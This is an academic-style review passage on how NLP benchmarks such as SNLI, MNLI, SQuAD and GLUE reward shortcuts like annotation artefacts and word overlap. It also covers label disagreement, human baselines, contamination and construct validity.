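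In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced each premise with a random one from the same dataset, which is faster than rewriting premises by hand. The two sentences are then almost always unrelated, so a model that answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should switch to "neutral". Across ten datasets and four tasks, they found that reliance on one part of the input depends mainly on the dataset. With more worked examples, GPT-3 became more accurate but less sensitive to these swaps.

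*Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) reports that when the premise contained nothing useful, a RoBERTa model was 23.3 points more accurate on SNLI's easy hypotheses than on its hard ones, where it scored below chance. Together with the results for rewritten premises, this suggests that such models use evidence from both the premise and the hypothesis, and rely mainly on the hypothesis when the premise doesn't determine the label.

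Researchers have also drawn this distinction in evaluations of AI agents. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examines tests in which a model has to find the step where an agent went wrong. Its method checks whether the model follows a superficial cue by moving the cue within the agent's record while leaving the error in place, so only the cue can explain a changed answer.

### Hypotheses written by language models

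Language models are cheaper than crowd workers, but the examples they write also contain recurring patterns. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave the SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, and collected about 134,000 training pairs from each. They then fine-tuned a hypothesis-only BERT on each dataset.

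| Training data | Tested on the same source | Tested on SNLI | Tested on GPT-4's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 72 | 72 | 88 |
| Llama 2 | 91 | 58 | 81 |
| Mistral | 86 | 51 | 72 |
| GPT-4 | 96 | 65 | 96 |

Wrong labels don't explain these results, at least for GPT-4. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, slightly more than the 92.7% for SNLI. GPT-4 wrote accurate but very repetitive sentences. Its contradictions include "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, and judging by the word counts, roughly a third of them mention swimming. A classifier trained on the crowd workers' sentences did better on GPT-4's than on the workers' own, so GPT-4's sentences seem to follow the same patterns more consistently.

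The models also copied from their instructions, as the crowd workers may have done. The word "someone" comes from the prompt's example of a neutral sentence, and all 4,092 of its occurrences in Llama 2's hypotheses are in neutral ones.

A fuller report, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), found that ten words were enough for a simple classifier to score above 60% on each model's data. On SNLI, a classifier with the same restriction barely beat always guessing the most common label. The models' sentences also contained gender stereotypes similar to those in SNLI, with words for men associated with violence, work and physical activity. All three models date from 2023, and nobody filtered their output, so the exact figures may not hold for newer models or curated datasets.

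Researchers now also use language models to repair inference data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) notes that every SNLI hypothesis containing the words "nobody is" is labelled contradiction, and adds altered examples written by a model to break such links. Gardner and colleagues' analysis suggests checking how often such edits change the label. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that unless the edits flip every feature, they remove single-word artefacts from biased data only if they change the label about half the time. Edits to a set of yes-or-no questions came close to that rate, and most of the artefacts disappeared. Edits to a set of film reviews changed the label every time, and the edited reviews had as many artefacts as the originals.

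Another remedy leaves the data unchanged but gives less weight in training to examples that a hypothesis-only model finds easy. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), removing this adjustment lowered SNLI accuracy by only 0.20 points. This result is little evidence of whether the remedy works, because the SNLI test set contains the same artefacts as the training data and a model can score higher by using them. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar reweighting on other datasets. With one setting, the score of a model trained on MNLI fell from 76.2% to 71.5% on MNLI but rose from 41.2% to 48.8% on JOCI, where MNLI's clues are misleading.

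## Shortcuts that models take on MNLI, SQuAD and SST-2

A pattern that predicts the labels distorts a model's score only if the model uses it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the input. They can write items on which the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer, or remove information a reader would need and check whether the model still answers correctly. Most of the well-known tests of this kind date from 2017 to 2021 and used models far weaker than current ones.

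### Word overlap on MNLI

In MNLI, a premise usually entails a hypothesis whose words all appear in the premise. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 training pairs that fit this rule and only 261 that break it. About half of the exceptions have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could treat them as a special case and keep the rule. They therefore built HANS, a challenge set that tests for three versions of the rule. The last two columns of the table give the accuracy of the smaller BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI.

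| Heuristic | The premise entails... | Example where it fails | BERT: entailed | BERT: not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence built from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 95 | 16 |
| Subsequence | any unbroken string of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 99 | 4 |
| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 98 | 16 |

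HANS has 30 sentence templates with 1,000 pairs each. The heuristics give the right answer for half of the templates and the wrong answer for the rest. Guessing scores 50%, because HANS merges "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label, non-entailment. BERT had scored 84% on MNLI, but on HANS it answered "entailment" almost regardless of the sentence. ESIM got at most 2% of the non-entailed pairs right.

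The sentences are somewhat harder than MNLI's for people too. Crowd workers scored 76% and linguists 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so they were not following the heuristics.

When the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the MNLI training data, BERT scored about 100% on all six parts of HANS. They conclude that training on MNLI alone did too little to make BERT use the grammatical information it encoded. However, the extra pairs could also teach a new shortcut. In one experiment, the researchers left out passive sentences with an entailed hypothesis, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists", which entails "The tourists supported the authors". BERT then got every one of these wrong, probably because every similar passive sentence left in the added data was paired with a hypothesis it did not entail.

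A single training run does not reliably measure BERT's performance on HANS. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the output layer's starting weights and the order of the examples. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs ranged from 5% to 55%. On pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", it ranged from 0% to 66%. The BERT in the first study had scored 0% on these pairs.

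An MNLI score therefore doesn't show whether a run uses word order or mostly ignores it. But even the best runs were only modestly above chance on the swapped pairs, and no run got more than 4% of the non-entailed passives right. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later work found the better and worse runs in separate basins of the loss landscape, which suggests that they are two distinct solutions to MNLI.

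### Distracting sentences in SQuAD

SQuAD is harder than MNLI to solve from only part of the input. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained QANet, then one of the best systems, on versions of SQuAD in which either the question or the passage was useless. With random questions, its F1 fell from 79.1 to 14.8. It fell to 4.0 when they kept the questions but replaced each passage with random words and scattered the possible answers among them. They call SQuAD an unusually carefully designed benchmark.

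But a system can need both the question and the passage and still do no more than pick a suitable name from the sentence most like the question. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested for this by adding a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", their program worked as follows:

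1. It replaced some of the question's words with opposites or similar names, so "ABC" became "NBC" and "domestic" became "foreign".
2. It chose a false answer of roughly the right type, in this case "Central Park".
3. It combined the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."

Crowd workers then corrected the grammar, and other workers rejected any sentence that contradicted the true answer. The program added the approved sentence to the end of the paragraph.

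When the researchers tried up to five versions of the sentence on each model and kept the most damaging, the average F1 of 16 models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. People's F1 also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but choosing the worst of several attempts lowers anyone's score. With one version chosen at random, people scored 89.2 and the models averaged 46.6. In four models examined closely, 96.6% of new errors were cases where the model took its answer from the added sentence, compared with 27.3% of people's new errors.

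Training the BiDAF model on paragraphs with a distractor sentence added at the end raised its F1 on such paragraphs from 34.8 to 70.4. But when Jia and Liang put the distractor at the start and used different false answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual false answers.

### Sentiment words in SST-2

A single word in a film review often shows whether the review is positive or negative. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, examined the SST-2 sentences that a RoBERTa model classified correctly in all five shuffled versions, about 65% of the development set. They used LIME, which hides random sets of words to estimate how much each word contributes to the prediction. When the most important word was on a list of positive words, the sentence was always positive, and when it was on a list of negative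 words, the sentence was negative 94.4% of the time. They estimate that a single word is enough to predict the labels of at least 60% of the development set.

That estimate is probably too generous. The lists contained only 57% of the most important words, so the result directly covers about 37% of the development set. LIME also picks the word that contributes most to the model's prediction, and the model classified all of these sentences correctly, so LIME will seldom pick a positive word in a negative sentence. The experiment shows that the model relies on sentiment words, but someone without the model would still have to work out which word in a mixed review matters.

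Classifiers can also use names as shortcuts. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) describes text classifiers trained on data in which certain names were planted alongside one label. Attention heads in the later layers focused on those names and changed the prediction. Disabling the heads greatly weakened the shortcut and had little effect on the rest of the classification. Because the names were planted, this shows that a classifier will use such an association, but not that the names already in SST-2 have the same effect.

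A model that relies on single words should also have trouble with negation. Recent evidence of this comes from generative models, though not from sentiment classification. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that open-weight models often complete negative prompts as if they were positive, as in "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". The negation made the wrong answer less probable, but often not by enough to prevent it. Disabling some attention modules largely restored the right preference, so the models process the negation but a stronger shortcut outweighs it.

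### Shuffling the words

Pham and colleagues also measured how much word order matters on GLUE. They started with examples that fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT models classified correctly, balanced the two labels, and shuffled the words of one sentence in each. Accuracy therefore starts at 100%, and a model that guesses after shuffling scores 50%. If $p$ is accuracy after shuffling, the sensitivity to word order is

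$$s=\frac{100-p}{100-50}$$

| Task | Accuracy after shuffling | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA (acceptability) | 50.7 | 0.99 |
| SST-2 | 84.0 | 0.32 |
| QNLI (converted from SQuAD) | 89.4 | 0.21 |

The models can detect scrambled sentences, since they do so on CoLA. But on QNLI, their predictions often stayed the same even when reordering the words changed the meaning. For example, one text says that a man named Phillips managed the Apollo programme, and a RoBERTa model judged that the text answered the question "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?"

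Pham and colleagues traced part of this behaviour to 15 of the model's 144 attention heads, which link similar words in the question and the text regardless of their positions. Disabling these heads reduced accuracy from 100% to 75.5%, while disabling 15 random heads reduced it only to 97.0%. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than shuffling alone, because it identifies a mechanism that the correct answers depend on.

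In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) shuffled both sentences of each natural language inference pair in 100 different ways, so that no word kept its place. On MNLI, the larger RoBERTa labelled 90.6% of the original pairs correctly, and it gave the correct label to 70.7% of the shuffled versions of those pairs. It also labelled at least one shuffled version correctly for 98.7% of all pairs, but this figure means little because a program that guessed among three labels 100 times would almost certainly be right at least once.

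Two experts who labelled 200 shuffled pairs scored 58% and 38%. The researchers had chosen only pairs that RoBERTa labelled correctly, so these scores don't allow a fair comparison between people and the model.

It isn't obvious what a model should do with a scrambled sentence. Sinha and colleagues argue that such a sentence has no truth conditions and so can't entail anything. That makes sense for inference, but a person asked to rate the sentiment of "the film thrilling performances are 's" would reasonably say "positive". Shuffling experiments therefore mainly show that these benchmarks seldom require word order.

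Retraining experiments support this interpretation. Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about shuffled pairs. The share of MNLI pairs for which it labelled at least one shuffled version correctly fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, while its accuracy on normal pairs rose from 90.5% to 90.8%. Pham and colleagues first trained RoBERTa to detect swapped words and then fine-tuned it as usual. It became much more sensitive to word order, but its average F1 on SQuAD 2.0 rose only from 80.62 to 80.75, and its accuracy on SST-2 fell from 94.50% to 94.22%.

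### Three ways to build harder data

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed that people who know a dataset well make small changes to its test items, usually ones that change the right answer. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set. For example, "The performances are thrilling" could become "The performances are anything but thrilling". A model that only looks for "thrilling" will get one of the two wrong. Srikanth and Rudinger's rewritten premises work in much the same way. Contrast sets improve the measurement without changing the model, but they tend to be small because they take careful work by hand.

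*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) applies the same idea to training, using counterfactually edited data. People revised the premises or hypotheses of SNLI pairs to change their labels. The table shows a model's accuracy after training on different data.

| Training data | Original test pairs | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
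| 500,000 original pairs | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |
| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 8,300 pairs, original and revised | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |

Mixing revised pairs into a training set of the same size raised accuracy on revised premises by 20 points and lowered it on unrevised pairs by about four. On revised premises, training on this small mixed set gave accuracy ten points higher than training on 500,000 unrevised pairs. The edits also removed most of the clues in the hypotheses, since the accuracy of a hypothesis-only model fell from 69% to 44%. However, the same editing process produced the revised training and test pairs, so part of the improvement may come from learning the editors' habits.

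Editing by hand is slow, and minimal edits tend to be simple and similar to one another. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to rewrite reviews more freely and reverse their sentiment. Training on these rewrites improved sentiment classification on both familiar and new kinds of text, and in some settings worked better than training on hand-edited data.

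In adversarial collection, people write new items that a strong model gets wrong. ANLI, an inference benchmark, was built this way in three rounds. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis scores 42 to 43% on ANLI, compared with 54% on MNLI, so the hypotheses still contain clues to the label, but weaker ones. Word order also matters more on ANLI, with a sensitivity of 0.63 in Pham and colleagues' test. Because the items are selected for being difficult for particular models, a score on them does not estimate how often a model would be right about ordinary sentences, and a different model may find other clues in them.

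### What has changed with newer models

Models fine-tuned on MNLI still tend to fail on the non-entailed pairs in HANS. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that an ordinarily trained BERT got 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% of these pairs right for the three heuristics. Product-of-experts training, which gives less weight to examples that a shortcut can solve, raised these figures to 54.3%, 15.3% and 29.0%. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), a fine-tuned model answered "entailment" for 94.7% of the pairs in HANS, where half are entailed. Adding a graph of each sentence's meaning to the input made the model answer "non-entailment" for about 87%.

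Larger generative models still take shortcuts to some extent after fine-tuning. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) trained LLaMA and Qwen models on a small part of MNLI. Adding a stated principle of the task to the training improved their HANS scores, mostly on non-entailed pairs, so ordinary fine-tuning had left avoidable errors on those pairs.

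*Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) tested models on SQuAD passages with naturally occurring changes. Many of the altered items that caused errors in BERT-style models also caused errors in generative ones.

The most direct comparison of old and new models is by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* They gave MNLI and ANLI to fine-tuned RoBERTa models and eight prompted language models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, and then removed all the nouns from the input. To compare models with different starting scores, they calculated the share of above-chance performance that survives:

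$$R=100\cdot\frac{s_{\text{damaged}}-c}{s_{\text{clean}}-c}$$

Here $s$ is accuracy and $c$ is chance, which is 33.3% for three labels. RoBERTa scored 87.8% on normal MNLI pairs and about 72.6% when the nouns were removed, so its $R$ is 72. Damaged input made some models repeat one answer. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of the MNLI pairs without nouns. The researchers corrected for a constant preference for one label where possible, which raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's $R$ from 22 to 49.

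| Model | MNLI: clean | MNLI: $R$ without nouns | ANLI: clean | ANLI: $R$ without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

Every model that answers directly kept much more of its performance on MNLI than on ANLI. Only Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept a similar share on both. This is weak evidence about reasoning models in general, because it comes from one model tested on 400 items per task. On SST-2, the sentiment task, performance still mostly survives such damage.

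The models might have seen MNLI in pretraining and recognised the damaged items. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made new inference pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, some in MNLI's style and some with instructions to avoid its best-known clues. Volunteers checked the labels. The table shows the range of $R$ across models.

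| Damage | MNLI style | Without the clues |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns removed | 50–75 | 37–57 |
| Only nouns and verbs kept | 42–59 | 62–74 |

Removing nouns leaves words like "not" in place, and accuracy then falls less on the MNLI-style items than on the other set. Keeping only nouns and verbs deletes those words, and accuracy then falls more on the MNLI-style items. Memorisation can't explain this reversal, and neither can a general difference in difficulty, which would favour the same items both times. However, the two sets differ in other ways, such as hypothesis length, and most items had only one human annotator.

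All eight models scored between 93% and 98% on the intact new pairs without clues, so they can draw simple inferences when MNLI's usual clues are absent. The best scores on ANLI have also risen well above RoBERTa's 56.1%. The models still respond to the clues when most of the other input is removed, but this no longer shows that they depend on the clues when given complete sentences.

Prompting alone does not explain the improvement. OLMo 3 7B was prompted, yet it scored lower on ANLI than the fine-tuned RoBERTa. The 32B version, trained on the same data, scored ten points higher than the 7B one, which suggests that model size matters. Prompted models also still rely on clues, as the $R$ values for MNLI show. They may be somewhat more sensitive to word order. The open-weight models kept 32 to 52% of their performance on shuffled MNLI pairs, while the figures from Sinha and colleagues imply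 roughly 60% for their fine-tuned RoBERTa. However, the two studies shuffled differently.

Prompting could matter most on HANS, because a prompted model hasn't had the fine-tuning that rewards the overlap rule. To separate this effect from the effect of using a better model, researchers would have to test the same model on HANS both with prompting and after fine-tuning on MNLI.

Newer models can also answer from what they already know, a shortcut that older models largely lacked. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the evidence from BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes-or-no questions, and the models kept 64 to 89% of their above-chance performance. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so a current model could probably answer many of its questions without reading them. QANet's question-only score of 4.0 doesn't show whether current models can do this.

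## Whether high scores measure language understanding

The larger BERT model correctly labeled 86.7% of MNLI's matched test pairs. How far this supports the claim that BERT understands English depends on MNLI's construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability people use it to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe a trait such as personality directly and have to argue that their questionnaire measures it. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply the term to language models and warn that a high score on a benchmark with low construct validity can mislead.

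The step from an MNLI score to a claim about understanding rests on five assumptions:

- The labels are correct.
- The items represent the range of language that the claim covers.
- A model can't find the answers by a shortcut.
- The model did not meet the test items in training.
- Doing the task well is what the claim means by "understanding".

MNLI's annotation artefacts and BERT's results on HANS show that the assumption about shortcuts is false for MNLI. The other assumptions can fail even in a dataset without artefacts.

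### When people disagree about the answer

Five annotators labeled each MNLI test pair, and all five agreed on only 58.2% of the pairs. A majority vote corrects mistakes made through carelessness, but where annotators read the sentences differently, there may be no single correct answer.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, took 100 pairs from each of five inference datasets and had 50 people rate each pair, using a slider to show how likely the hypothesis was given the premise. Careless errors should scatter the ratings around one value, so the researchers tested whether one bell curve or a mixture of several better predicted ratings they had held back. One curve was enough for most pairs, but for 20% of the pairs, a second curve had more than a fifth of the mixture's weight. For example, people disagreed about whether swatting something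 has to be forceful.

In a further experiment, raters disagreed more when they saw more context. The variance of their ratings was 0.34 for two words, 0.41 for two sentences, and 0.56 for a paragraph and a sentence. Most people agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. After they read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, some thought the text ruled picnicking out and others still thought it left the matter open. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski caution that longer texts are also more tiring to judge.

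Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected 100 new labels for each of about 3,100 SNLI and MNLI development items on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. The majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. In one item, the premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 new labels were neutral.

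These changes affect 3.8% of SNLI's whole development set and 5.1% of MNLI's. The true figures are probably higher, since nobody relabelled the rest. A model that always agreed with the majority of a large group would therefore score at most about 95% on the MNLI development set.

The new labels also change how models compare with people. The table shows accuracy on the low-agreement MNLI items, and the human figures are based on a sample of 200.

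| | Original label | Majority of 100 new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Larger RoBERTa | 67 | 64 |
| Majority of another 100 people | 66 | 86 |

RoBERTa matches human performance on the original labels but falls 22 points behind people on the new ones. One plausible reason is that the five original labels included the one the hypothesis writer intended, and artefacts in the wording help a model guess that label.

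Across the SNLI and MNLI items, model accuracy fell from about 90% where people agreed most to about 50% where they agreed least. Nie and colleagues doubt that further gains on these benchmarks would mean much, because most of the remaining errors are on items that people dispute. Like Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, they want models to predict the distribution of people's answers. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) instead proposes writing out the different readings of an ambiguous sentence pair and classifying each one.

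Some benchmark labels are wrong. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) reports errors in SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE. In one example, the passage explains that shower gel is a perfectly good substitute for shampoo, but the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is yes. The paper gives examples rather than an error rate, so they don't show how much such mistakes affect the scores.

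### What the human scores measured

Claims that a model has reached human level on GLUE refer to a baseline that Nangia and Bowman (2019) reported in *Human vs. Muppet*. For each task, they sampled up to 500 test items and took the majority vote of five crowd workers, each of whom had practised on 20 examples. They call this a conservative estimate of human performance. BigBird, a variant of BERT, had the best GLUE score at the time.

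| | GLUE average | SST-2 | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.1 | 97.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| Larger BERT | 80.5 | 94.9 | 86.7 | 85.9 |
| BigBird | 83.9 | 95.6 | 87.9 | 87.4 |
| People, unanimous items | 93.7 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 99.2 |
| Larger BERT, unanimous items | 83.5 | 97.5 | 96.4 | 90.8 |

The last two rows cover only items on which all five workers gave the same answer. People score much higher on these items, which suggests that many of their "errors" were on items with debatable or badly defined answers.

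BERT outscored people on three of the nine GLUE tasks. Its lead was largest in judging whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, where it scored 89.3% and people scored 80.4%. Nangia and Bowman could not write short instructions that matched the official labels, so their workers had little chance of learning the labelling rule. BERT had learned it from 364,000 examples. When Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned BERT on only 500, its accuracy fell to 75.4%.

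Models soon passed the human scores on other benchmarks. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) reported that systems had approached or exceeded human scores on all nine GLUE tasks and had long exceeded them on SQuAD 2.0. SuperGLUE's organisers had to reject most of the tasks researchers proposed, because BERT already did at least as well on them as a majority vote of crowd workers. By 2023, the human baseline ranked 23rd on GLUE, 8th on SuperGLUE and 30th on SQuAD 2.0.

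Declerck and colleagues examined how researchers obtained these human scores. For the first version of SQuAD, researchers scored one worker's answer against the other workers' answers. The instructions advised workers to complete five questions in two minutes. The best system beat the human score by 8.3 points on exact match. For SQuAD 2.0, where the human answer was a majority vote, the lead was 4.1 points.

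Exact match gives no credit to a person who marks "under gravity" when the others marked "gravity". A fine-tuned model is trained on tens of thousands of marked answers and can learn how much text workers usually include. Part of its lead may come from learning this convention rather than from better reading. The smaller lead over a majority vote fits this explanation, though the two versions also differ in other ways.

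Most human scores on SuperGLUE come from 100 items per task. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, people scored 89.0% and the best system scored 92.4%. The human score has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the difference does not establish that the system outperforms people. On a diagnostic set covering specific linguistic phenomena, the best of the five leading systems scored 72.9 and people scored 76.6.

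Current models are far more capable than earlier ones, but their scores on the old benchmarks hardly show it. In Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's tests, Grok 4.7 scored 71.8% on MNLI, well below BERT in 2018, but did far better than a fine-tuned RoBERTa on the harder ANLI. BERT does not understand English better than Grok 4.7; it probably scored higher on MNLI because fine-tuning taught it to draw the line between "likely" and "definitely true" where MNLI's annotators drew it.

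Prompting alone can't explain Grok's low score, since the much smaller OLMo 3 32B was also prompted and scored 89.3%. OLMo may have learned the convention from similar examples in its training data.

### Leaked and unrepresentative items

Benchmarks are public, so their items can end up in the text that later models train on. Even BERT had an advantage of this kind on SQuAD. Much of its pretraining text came from English Wikipedia, as did SQuAD's passages, so that text would have included the passages but not the questions or the marked answers.

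Nangia and Bowman suggest that overlap between BERT's pretraining text and SQuAD's passages may explain why BERT needed so few examples for QNLI, the GLUE task based on SQuAD. With 500 training examples instead of the full set, BERT's accuracy fell only from 92.7% to 85.7% on QNLI, compared with a fall from 86.7% to 61.8% on MNLI. But accuracy also fell only slightly on SST-2, which uses film reviews, from 94.9% to 88.1%. The QNLI result could therefore have occurred without familiar passages, perhaps because the task is easier to learn.

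A more direct test is to write new items of the same kind. Bean and colleagues cite a test in which models did significantly worse on new questions modelled on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They take this as a likely sign of leakage, though new questions can also be harder. In language inference, by contrast, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's models scored 93 to 98% on pairs based on very recent Wikipedia text, so their ability to draw simple inferences can't depend on having memorised the pairs.

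A benchmark can also lose its value even if none of its test items leak. If hundreds of teams keep the methods that raise a score and drop the rest, the methods that remain will suit that test. Bean and colleagues regard this as a form of contamination. They recommend that benchmark builders keep some items secret and check whether a model has seen the public ones.

Even when test items are kept secret, they still need to represent the ability being tested. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes how GLUE's creators collected 30 task proposals in an informal survey of colleagues, then narrowed the list largely on practical grounds such as licences and file formats. GLUE covers only English and gives little attention to pragmatics, or what speakers mean beyond what their words state, so a model could do well on all nine tasks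 and still fail to understand a hint. SQuAD and SNLI have a related problem, because crowd workers wrote SQuAD's questions and SNLI's hypotheses for pay, not to learn anything.

### Can researchers repair the benchmarks?

Bowman and Dahl think that they can, and set four criteria:

1. **Validity:** a higher score should be strong evidence that a system is better at the task. The items must cover the relevant range of language and contain too few artefacts for a system to approach human scores in any other way.
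2. **Reliable labels:** builders should remove errors and deal properly with ambiguous items.
3. **Statistical power:** the test set should be large and hard enough to detect any difference that matters.
4. **Social bias:** the benchmark should reveal harmful biases and not reward them.

Bowman and Dahl (2021) distinguish labeling errors caused by carelessness or vague instructions, which better procedures can mostly prevent, from legitimate disagreement. For example, most American English speakers would say that "Ed ate a burrito" does not entail "Ed ate a sandwich", but some officials have argued that a burrito is a sandwich. Benchmark builders can discard such items or ask models to predict how people's answers are split.

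As models improve, benchmarks need more test items to detect further gains. Near 80% accuracy, a few thousand items are enough to detect a gain of one point. Detecting a gain from 98% to 98.1%, which removes the same proportion of errors, takes about a hundred times as many. Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 inference items with ten labels each would cost over a million dollars.

They reject the popular alternative of keeping only items that a particular model gets wrong. This makes a test hard, but it may remove whole areas of language that the model already handles. A new model can also look better merely by making different mistakes, because the test no longer includes the items that would reveal those mistakes.

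They find validity the hardest criterion to make precise. They know of no simple test for it and say there is no general way to prove that a benchmark measures the task it is meant to represent.

Raji and colleagues think that improving a benchmark can't make it a valid measure of general ability. Their paper's title refers to a children's book in which Grover, the Sesame Street character, visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. Its rooms are arbitrary, with one devoted to carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Any dataset is similarly finite and reflects its makers' choices, and adding more tasks to GLUE wouldn't change that.

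The two positions are closer than they seem. Bowman and Dahl want a valid measure of a specific task in a specific variety of language and subject area. Raji and colleagues accept benchmarks with that limited scope, but object to treating the average of nine such scores as a measure of general language understanding.

Benchmark builders often neglect the issue. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

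| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it tests | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares itself with benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Reports uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Even when a definition was given, it was contested in 47.8% of cases. The percentages are approximate because reviewers of the same papers agreed only moderately. They are also based mostly on recent benchmarks, so they describe a persistent habit in the field rather than particular faults in SST-2, MNLI or SQuAD.

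One way to test validity is to check whether benchmarks meant to measure the same ability rank models more similarly than benchmarks meant to measure different abilities. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks matched those on knowledge benchmarks about as well as they matched those on other reasoning benchmarks. Across reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared ability did.

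The effect of format is a clear warning, since the way a test is scored shouldn't matter so much. The overlap between reasoning and knowledge is harder to interpret, because scores on tests of different abilities can rise together, just as pupils who are good at physics are often good at chemistry. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate out a general ability that could raise a model's scores on everything.

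### Form and meaning

Even a perfect inference test would need a definition of understanding. In formal semantics, a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible situation in which the premise is true. Language technology usually uses a looser definition, in which a typical reader of the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is most likely true. A woman wearing headphones may be listening to nothing, so the formal definition rules out entailment, but three of the original five annotators had a reasonable case under the looser one. A model can follow either definition, but many people use "understanding" to mean a connection between words and the world.

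Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, make this connection part of their definition. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the purposes for which people use them:

$$M\subseteq E\times I$$

Bender and Koller define understanding an expression as recovering the intent behind it. The intent behind "Open the window!", for example, involves an actual window. They argue that a language model can't learn which intents go with which expressions from its training text, because the text contains only the expressions.

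Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting B's replies. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

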